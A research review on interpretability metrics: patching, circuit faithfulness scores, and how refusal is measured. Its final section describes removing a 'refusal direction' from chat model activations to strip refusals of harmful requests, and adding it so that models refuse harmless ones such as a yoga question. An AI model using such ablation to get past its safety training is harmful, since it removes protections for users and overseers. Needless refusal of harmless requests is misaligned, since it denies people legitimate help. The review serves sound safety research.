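Noise leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13 in the corrupted run. That is far enough above zero for negative heads to lower it, so probability reveals both of them. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. Probability no longer revealed either negative head, but logit difference still revealed both.

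With noise, however, head 0.10 looked harmful when measured by probability or KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism they were trying to study. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58 per cent of their attention on "Mary". Under noise, they put 26 per cent on "Mary" and 21 per cent on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads repaired the attention pattern under token replacement but not under noise.

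The choice of which words to corrupt affected the results more than the choice of metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", no metric detected name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, under both noise and token replacement, but no metric detected any S-inhibition heads. KL divergence detected both negative heads in the first experiment but neither in the second.

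This is partly expected. Changing the second "John" alters which name the model should choose, so patching traces how it makes that choice. Replacing the other two names alters which names are available, so patching traces where the model copies them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions when a task allows it.

### Automated pruning with two metrics

The automatic circuit discovery algorithm (ACDC) of Conmy and colleagues uses the metric thousands of times in a row, so a bias in the metric can affect every decision. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

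1. Start with all of the model's connections and a threshold chosen in advance.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of what remains.
4. If KL has risen by less than the threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the component's other incoming connections, then move on to the next component towards the input.

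Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the current KL is 0.20. Cutting one connection raises KL to 0.23, so the program deletes it. Cutting the next would raise KL from 0.23 to 0.30, so the program keeps it. The program always compares against the current circuit, so many small losses can add up.

To use logit difference instead, Conmy and colleagues changed only the deletion rule. The program deletes a connection unless doing so lowers the logit difference by at least the threshold. Cutting off a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so the program deletes it at any threshold. The search therefore never recovered the negative heads with this metric. Zhang and Nanda found both heads with logit difference because they looked for large effects in either direction.

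A search that uses KL divergence can in principle keep negative heads, which work against the correct answer, because removing them changes the model's output. In practice, switching to KL divergence made little difference. At a threshold of 0.0575, the search returned nine heads, all from the published circuit and none of them negative. At 0.00398, it kept 443 connections, including some from both negative heads, but also included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

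Conmy and colleagues compared the metrics by how well the search recovered published circuits. At each threshold, they calculated the share of the published circuit's connections that the search kept and the share of all other connections that it wrongly kept. They plotted one share against the other and used the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect search, to summarise how well the search did across all thresholds.

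They ran the same comparison with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep instead of pruning connections one by one. The task metric was logit difference for the indirect-object and Python documentation tasks, and probability difference for the year-completion task.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork probing, KL | Subnetwork probing, task metric |
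|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Completing years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The task metric did far worse on two of the three tasks with ACDC but clearly worse on only one with subnetwork probing, so the problem comes partly from how a metric interacts with the search procedure. A third method, which ranks components by gradients, scored 0.836 on the indirect-object task with logit difference, far above ACDC's 0.589.

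On the documentation task, where Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC did better with the task metric, the areas they report slightly favour KL.

Changing the ablation method had effects of similar size. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, ACDC's area under the curve with the KL metric fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on the indirect-object task and from 0.853 to 0.701 on the year-completion task.

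These scores also depend on the published circuits being correct. Conmy and colleagues warn that those circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. Their version of the indirect-object circuit has 1,041 connections, because they linked every head in one class to every head in the next. They tested that task on only 50 prompts from a single template.

On the documentation task, overlap with the published circuit is a poor guide to performance. The full model favours the correct variable name by an average logit difference of 0.48. The published circuit, with 37 connections, scores −1.6, so it favours the wrong names on average. Using KL, ACDC did well at recovering this circuit. It found a very similar one with 34 connections, but that one scores −1.7 and also fails at the task.

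When Conmy and colleagues ran the search with logit difference, the resulting circuit had 98 connections and scored 0.32. Its KL divergence from the full model was also lower, 0.67 compared with 1.2, although this may be because the circuit is almost three times as large.

### The same circuit scored in several ways

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed how published circuits were scored but not the circuits themselves. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure for patching or ablation. For the indirect-object circuit, they kept logit difference as the underlying measure, so the variation came from how they removed the rest of the model and averaged over prompts.

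One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component such as an attention head, and ablating it changes what every later component receives. Ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose a circuit has heads A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. If we ablate every node outside the circuit, A can still send information directly to C, even though the circuit doesn't include that connection. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks it.

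Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. When they limited the ablation to the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favours "Mary" over "John" by more than the full model does. They find this concerning because the edge test matches the original hypothesis most closely.

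Several smaller choices also moved the score:

- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies.
- Calculating the average activation from more reference prompts gave higher scores.
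- Prompts that mention "Mary" first scored differently from otherwise similar prompts that mention "John" first.

The order of averaging matters even when the model runs are identical. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a difference of 2 on both.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
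| Ratio of means | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Mean of ratios | | | 125% |

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means, which averages the logit differences first and then divides. The circuit recovers 80 per cent by that formula, which makes it look a little too weak. The mean of ratios, which calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages them, gives 125 per cent and makes the same circuit look too strong. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores from the mean of ratios on the real circuit.

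The ratio of means weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts four times as much as prompt 2 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80). The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally. Neither average shows that the circuit's logit difference is half the full model's on prompt 1 and double the full model's on prompt 2.

The mean of ratios is also unstable when the full model's difference between the two names is close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000 per cent. If the full model's difference is −0.1, the same circuit scores −2,000 per cent, even though it picks the right name and the full model doesn't. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The ratio of means is less affected by a few such prompts, but it can hide large errors that cancel. Even among the middle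 half of prompts, scores varied by as much as 50 percentage points, so Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

The choice of ablation method can also change what counts as chance performance. They also tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model scored about that when they replaced all its activations with averages. Accuracy fell to zero when they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, because this supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. An accuracy of 30 per cent would therefore be a clear sign of recall under the second method, although it would be no better than chance when using averages.

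Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose workings were known because researchers had compiled it from a written program. At each point in a sequence, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position. Position is the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

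Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched mainly by swapping in values from other prompts, so their search appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit, all three search methods they tried scored perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts and the choice of ablation together define a task. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation also tests whether the circuit outputs a name at all, while mean ablation leaves the model's tendency to output a name in place. A circuit could reasonably score well under one ablation and badly under the other.

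### When metrics agree

Some findings held when the metric changed. Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete the second of two years so that it is later than the first. When they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, they found heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 with all three metrics (probability, logit difference and KL divergence), and the results differed only for three other heads. In the Python documentation task, they found heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the end of the prompt with every metric and both corruption methods, usually with the largest effects. Earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the correct variable name to the output.

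A strong component with a direct effect on the answer will usually stand out on any of these metrics. Results are more likely to differ between metrics for components that are weak, harmful or relevant to only part of the output.

In a more recent example, *Weight Patching* finds that KL divergence and a vector measure agree. The experiment copies activations, one component at a time, from a model trained to follow instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters, into the base version of that model. The paper compares the two metrics only for components in the later layers. For those components, the vector measure is how closely the final layer's vector points in a direction associated with the instruction.

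The two measurements may agree partly because they are taken close together in the model. The model calculates its logits from the final layer's vector, so a patch that moves this vector towards the trained model's will often move the probabilities the same way. Agreement between KL and a measure taken many layers earlier would be more surprising.

The behaviour being studied may also help the two measures in *Weight Patching* agree. An instruction to write in capitals changes the preferred token at almost every step, so the change that KL measures is large and relevant. In the indirect-object task, by contrast, the choice between two names is only part of what KL measures. Both measures in *Weight Patching* also use the trained model as their reference, so a component that makes the base model behave much more like the trained model should score well on both.

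Two metrics can produce similar patterns and still disagree about individual components. The paper reports no overlap figure for the two metrics, but it does for another comparison, between exact weight patching and a faster gradient estimate. Those two methods' lists of the 20 most important heads shared about two thirds of their members, which the paper describes as close enough for a first screening. A similar overlap between the two metrics would support a claim about which layers matter, but about a third of the top heads would still depend on the choice of metric.

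## Tests of whether faithfulness scores pick the better circuit

When two metrics disagree about a circuit, researchers need a separate way to judge whether the circuit is good. They have compared new circuits with published ones, checked how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, and used models whose mechanism they know in advance.

### Overlap with a published circuit

Conmy and colleagues judged a search method by how much of a published circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit that does well on this measure is also faithful. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the components in the published indirect-object circuit had zero faithfulness, meaning that it favoured "Mary" no more than the full model does on corrupted prompts. The equivalent circuit for the year-completion task had a faithfulness of 51 per cent.

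A circuit may lose much of its faithfulness when a single edge is missing. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit had more in common with the circuit from real patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think EAP's circuit lacked one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured the circuits' overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, as you would expect if unrelated circuits fail on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeed. Between those extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a thing's category and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit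 scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task, a difference that overlap can't predict because it is the same in both directions.

### Scoring pairs of circuits twice

These results show that overlap and faithfulness can differ, but they don't show that faithfulness picks the right circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by giving every circuit two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts:

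- **Validation faithfulness (F)** is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Geng and colleagues calculated it with resample, mean and zero ablation.
- **Held-out agreement (Q)** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, including when the model is wrong. This score always uses resampling, with replacement activations from three other prompts in turn. For the year-completion task, Q is instead the share of answers that are later than the starting year.

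F misranks a pair if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F. Suppose circuit A agrees with the model on 95 per cent of prompts and has an F of −0.30, while circuit B agrees on 90 per cent and has an F of −0.20. A researcher who chose by F would pick B and lose 5 percentage points of agreement. Both circuits in a pair are the same size, because a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the model's behaviour. Ties don't count as misrankings.

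Four of the 14 tasks have published circuits: the indirect-object task, year completion, Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers with specified mechanisms, so researchers know the correct circuit for each.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited each known circuit instead of using a search method. They removed some of its connections (or attention heads, for acronyms) and added the same number from elsewhere in the model. They replaced between one connection and 75 per cent of the circuit, usually making 30 random versions at each level. The table shows the share of pairs of edited circuits that F misranked, with the average loss of Q in those pairs in brackets.

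| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Completing years | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the year-completion task with zero ablation, choosing by F was worse than choosing at random. On the InterpBench tasks, F misranked 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs with resampling and up to 70.2 per cent with zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with its edited versions, however, F misranked only 3.9 per cent of pairs with zero ablation, compared with 33.9 per cent with mean ablation.

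### Choosing between discovered circuits

Researchers normally choose between circuits that a search has found, so Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times on each task. They used EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges. They then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. These are the shares of pairs that F misranked with resampling:

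| Search method | Published-circuit tasks | InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 16.2% |

EAP-IG's 2.5 per cent is weak evidence about the score, because on seven of the ten InterpBench tasks its circuits agreed with the model on essentially every prompt, and circuits with equal Q can't be misranked.

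On the published-circuit tasks, F misranked discovered circuits more often than edited ones, probably because the discovered circuits were closer in quality. On the indirect-object task, for example, average agreement fell from 99 per cent for circuits with one edit to 48 per cent for the most heavily edited ones, and a pair from opposite ends of that range is easy to rank. The circuits that EAP-IG discovered for the same task averaged 98 per cent.

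Most of the mistakes were also small. With resampling, F misranked 959 pairs of discovered circuits on the published-circuit tasks. The median loss was 0.67 points, and the loss was 5 points or more for only 36 pairs. On the indirect-object task, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so a loss of 0.67 points means two more answers differed from the model's.

Differences this small could come from the choice of prompts. F and Q use different prompts, so some circuits would change rank even if both scores used the same formula. To separate this sampling error from an effect of the metric, we would need to know how often answer agreement ranks circuits differently on the first 100 prompts than on the second 100.

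Losses were larger with zero ablation. F misranked 2,192 pairs, and 506 of them lost at least 5 points.

### The other metrics on the same runs

Geng and colleagues also calculated logit difference and probability difference from the same runs, with identical circuits, prompts and replacement activations, so only the formula for F could change the ranking. The table gives the share of pairs of discovered circuits that each metric misranked, pooled across the four search methods.

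| Tasks and ablation | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuits, resample | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Published circuits, mean | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Published circuits, zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| InterpBench, resample | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| InterpBench, mean | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| InterpBench, zero | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

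On the published-circuit tasks, changing the ablation made far more difference than changing the metric. On InterpBench, logit difference did much worse than the other two metrics, except with zero ablation.

The averages hide large differences on individual tasks. For edited Python documentation circuits with resampling, probability difference misranked 53 per cent of pairs, while KL and logit difference each misranked about 6 per cent. For edited indirect-object circuits with zero ablation, logit difference misranked 79 per cent and KL 20 per cent. On the year-completion task with zero ablation, KL misranked the most pairs, 53 per cent, and logit difference the fewest, 25 per cent.

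Some of these errors may follow from how Geng and colleagues defined the scores. For logit difference and probability difference, a higher value always counts as better, so circuits score better when they leave out harmful heads. But under Q, circuits usually score better when they match the model, even where the model is wrong.

Using several metrics together helps only partly. KL misranked 4,618 comparisons between discovered circuits on the published-circuit tasks, counting each pair once per ablation method. In 1,709 of these, neither of the other two metrics did. In 1,354, all three metrics gave the worse circuit the higher score, and in 144 of those the loss was at least 5 points.

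### Whether answer agreement is the right standard

Q is itself a metric, and it too comes from a model in which most connections carry replaced signals. KL and answer agreement can also rank two circuits differently without either being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 50 per cent, "John" 45 and "the" 5, and two circuits give the following:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | KL from the full model | Same top answer? |
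|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 46% | 49% | 5% | 0.003 | No |
| Circuit B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.69 | Yes |

Circuit A better describes how the model weighs the two names, although it narrowly picks the wrong one. Circuit B picks the right name but doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty. If every prompt looked like this, A would score better on KL and B would score better on Q, and Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked.

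Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can differ for this reason, but reply that the practical question is whether choosing by F leads researchers to circuits that reproduce substantially less of the model's behaviour. They also argue that Q tracks damage to the mechanism. The known InterpBench circuits agree with the full model on 97 to 100 per cent of answers, the published indirect-object circuit agrees on 99 per cent, and agreement generally falls as more of a circuit is replaced.

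Q is less convincing on some tasks. The published Python documentation circuit agrees with the model on only 34 per cent of prompts, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average. In one InterpBench model, circuits with three quarters of their connections replaced still agreed with the model on 90 per cent of answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

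The comparison is fairest when F uses resampling, because Q uses it too. When F uses zero ablation, the two scores differ in both formula and ablation method, so the 53.4 per cent on the year-completion task partly reflects the difference between zero ablation and resampling. A researcher who considered zero ablation the better test could attribute the result to a flaw in Q.

InterpBench provides a check that doesn't depend on Q, because the correct circuit is already known. Across 1,769 pairs of a known circuit and an edited version of it, KL with zero ablation misranked 539, including 364 by at least 5 points of agreement. Every known circuit had more than 97 per cent agreement, so an edited circuit couldn't have been 5 points better. In those 364 pairs, KL must have given the known circuit the lower score. Zero ablation can therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct circuit for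 a much worse one. With resampling, KL misranked only 50 pairs, none by as much as 5 points.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that KL and the share of the circuit's answers that differ from the model's were highly correlated in all their experiments. This is compatible with the misrankings, because two highly correlated measures can still rank nearly equal circuits differently.

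### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit. A circuit might score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it reproduces less of what the full model does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits that KL had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they kept the circuits the same but chose some of the places where ablation had replaced a signal and restored the value from the full model's run on the same prompt. They tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80 per cent of the receiving components down to 5 per cent. A pair counted as repaired if at least one selection made KL rank the originally better circuit higher on both sets of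 prompts.

This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that KL had misranked with resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore signals at the 5 per cent level, typically 17 connections into a single component.

The result shows that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistake. Each pair had up to 50 chances to flip, and if each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 92 per cent of pairs would flip at least once. The second set of prompts rules out selections that worked only on the first set, but a change to the ablation could still flip a close ranking on both. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, such as changing the same number of signals without restoring them. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute on its own, so Geng and colleagues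 present the procedure as a diagnostic tool rather than a new faithfulness score.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

Researchers often normalise faithfulness scores the way Zhang and Nanda normalised patching effects, with 0 for the full model's result on the corrupted prompt and 1 for its result on the clean prompt:

(circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Nothing keeps this score between 0 and 1. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They used multiple-choice marketing questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and measured the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. These are three of their results:

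| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, corrupting the prompt barely changes the result, so the formula divides by a small number and turns a gap of 0.14 between circuit and model into a score above 2. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted prompt, which makes the denominator negative, so the circuit scores above 1 even though it does worse than the model. Only the score on question 3 is straightforward to explain, because the circuit favours wrong options and does worse than the model does on the corrupted prompt.

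Wu and Barez propose a replacement that divides the distance between circuit and model by the distance between the clean and corrupted results. It caps this ratio at 1 and subtracts it from 1. The three circuits then score 0, 0.68 and 0. The new score treats overshooting and undershooting alike, which suits a measure of how closely a circuit matches the model. But it still depends on the denominator, and it gives the same score to the small miss on question 1 and the large one on question 3.

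Wu and colleagues, who proposed the reweighted version of EAP-IG, found that a circuit with a good average score can still score very badly on individual prompts. The worst scores tended to occur where the model's behaviour was weak, which makes the score's denominator small. They attribute most of these extreme values to the formula rather than to a failure of the circuit.

### Different circuits from different samples

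A search can return a different circuit even when the metric stays the same. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing the prompts but keeping each task's metric fixed, and the circuits varied between runs.

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits (Jaccard index) | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
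| Sampling the original prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Sampling with replacement, which leaves out some prompts and repeats others, produced the least consistent circuits. The paraphrasing row isn't fully comparable with the others because it excludes subject-verb agreement.

Next, they kept the data fixed and varied the type of EAP, the ablation, and how they combined scores across prompts. On the year-completion task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven set-ups produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. One of these six was the most typical circuit overall, and the other five had overlaps with it of only 0.09 to 0.57, so circuits with almost the same score could have very different connections.

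The circuits' small size may explain some of the instability. Méloux and colleagues began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected input to output. On the indirect-object task in the same model, the final circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Because these circuits all failed the task, their variation is weak evidence about how much successful circuits vary.

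Circuits can also differ because a model really does handle some prompts differently from others. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and kept the top 5 per cent of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
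|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture mostly combines two separate circuits, although it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Of its edges, 15 per cent appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit, and 28 per cent in both. A high faithfulness score can't show that a circuit contains two mechanisms.

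The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two or three people, across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on both variants, and in 7 neither did. Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges.

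But low overlap alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, changing only how common the tokens were in the training data and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different edges but generally worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, so they weren't simply too weak to find one.

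To distinguish these cases, researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts, and the result depends on how much of the model they leave intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, rather than only those the search selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid differences between circuits. Miller and colleagues had earlier found the opposite when they measured the indirect-object circuit by logit difference.

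InterpBench's own tests also keep all of a component's outgoing connections. To reproduce those tests, Geng and colleagues had to expand one circuit from 30 listed connections to 587.

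## Four ways to measure refusal and the mechanisms each one finds

Unlike the tasks in the circuit studies, refusal has no correct token or set of tokens to score. Researchers can instead measure the model's probabilities before it writes anything, the words of its response, how harmful that response is, or the model's internal representation of the request.

| Measurement | What researchers record | What it leaves out |
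|---|---|---|
| Opening probability | How likely the model is to begin with a stock refusal such as "I can't" | Refusals that begin differently, and everything after the opening |
| Refusal phrases | Whether the finished response contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" | Refusals in other words, and any help that follows an apology |
| Harm classifier | Whether another model labels the response as harmful | Why a response is harmless, and whether the model refused a harmless request |
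| Internal harm reading | Whether activations resemble those for typical harmful requests | What the model does about the request |

A researcher could search for the parts of a model that change any one of these numbers, but would not always find the same parts for each number.

### A direction from two averages

The best-known account of refusal is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, which they call a difference of means. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the direction would be (4, 0).

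To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations of 13 open chat models on harmless instructions and removed it on harmful ones. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions, and removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

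The calculation gives many candidate directions, because a model has different activations at each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues needed a quick way to compare them, so they used the opening probability. For each family of models, they listed the tokens that usually begin a refusal. For Llama 3, the only one was "I", as in "I cannot". They added up these tokens' probabilities to get P and took the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The log-odds are zero when P is 50 per cent and, unlike a probability, don't flatten out as P approaches 0 or 1.

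A candidate direction counted as sufficient to cause refusal if adding it raised the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions above zero. The chosen direction raised the average to 7.7 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, but only to 0.13 in the 70-billion-parameter version, or about 53 per cent.

Arditi and colleagues also excluded candidate directions close to the model's output. A direction there might lower the opening probability simply by stopping the model from producing the token "I", without stopping it from refusing.

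### A refusal score and a safety score

For their main results, Arditi and colleagues let the models write responses of up to 512 tokens and gave each response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains any of 12 stock phrases. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, labels the response safe. They added the safety score because phrase matching doesn't check whether a response is coherent or harmful.

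They give three examples in which the scores disagree about whether a model withheld help. All three come from models without the refusal direction.

| Request | Response | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the Earth is flat | An offer to help, then an explanation that the Earth is round | 0 | 1 |
| Instructions for a bomb | In effect, a recipe for a bath bomb | 0 | 1 |
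| A script for breaking into a laboratory's systems | A refusal, then an outline of how to break in | 1 | 0 |

The intervention worked on the first two requests if we use only the refusal score, although neither response contains anything harmful. The safety score alone doesn't distinguish those two responses from ordinary refusals, even though one is a correction and the other is a failed attempt to help.

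The flat-Earth response, which comes from a Llama 3 model, begins "I'm happy to help!" The opening probability would add another disagreement here, because it counts the first token, "I", towards refusal.

A safety score also can't be used to test whether the direction causes refusals of harmless instructions, because a list of yoga's benefits and a refusal to provide one are both safe.

A fall in the refusal score could also mean that the intervention had damaged the model. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the altered models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and most scores barely changed. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model with safety training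 may answer differently from one without it.

### Checking the opening against the whole response

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) checked a refusal metric, the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its response with "I can't", against finished responses. They generated responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human review to label each response as a refusal or not.

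"I can't" accounted for about 88 per cent of the refusals. On a sample with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, the metric's AUROC was 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1. The metric put about 24 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order.

The metric's average was much more accurate than its scores on individual prompts. The mean probability of "I can't" was 63.1 per cent on 2,500 of the harmful prompts, and the model had refused 62.7 per cent of all the harmful prompts. An opening metric can therefore estimate the overall refusal rate well even if it predicts poorly which prompts the model refuses. Interpretability studies often need accurate scores on individual prompts, because they relate each prompt's score to the activations on that prompt.

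In the same paper, the choice of metric also reversed a comparison between models. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests, then repeated the training without the examples their method had flagged as unhelpful. They scored each model by the probability of "I can't", which should be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, and also had a language model judge the responses.

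| Model | Correct, by opening probability | Correct, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Trained on all 200 examples | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| Trained without examples flagged by a formula | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Trained without examples flagged by human reviewers | 86.7% | 84.0% |

By opening probability, every fine-tuned model is better than the original. By the judge's labels, every one is worse.

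The training data probably explains part of the difference. Habibi and colleagues began every refusal in the training set with "I can't provide this." to match their metric. Training on all 200 examples raised the mean probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts by 35 points, to 98.3 per cent, and the share of harmful prompts that the judge counted as refused by 23 points, to 97 per cent. The fine-tuned models also refused many more harmless prompts by both metrics. The judge's ranking is uncertain, however, because the judge read only the first 30 tokens of responses to 200 prompts, and the gap between the original model and the one trained on all the examples is 11 prompts.

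A response that opens like a refusal can also turn into an answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied factual questions that small models tend to get wrong, where admitting ignorance would be better than inventing an answer. Intervening on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses that opened like refusals to 100 per cent. But a judge classed only about a third of those responses as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

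Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time. In this model, the direction seems to control the opening of the response and little else. Measuring only the first token would have suggested that the direction completely controls refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, 87 per cent of the openings led to refusals under a strong intervention and 30 to 40 per cent under weaker ones.

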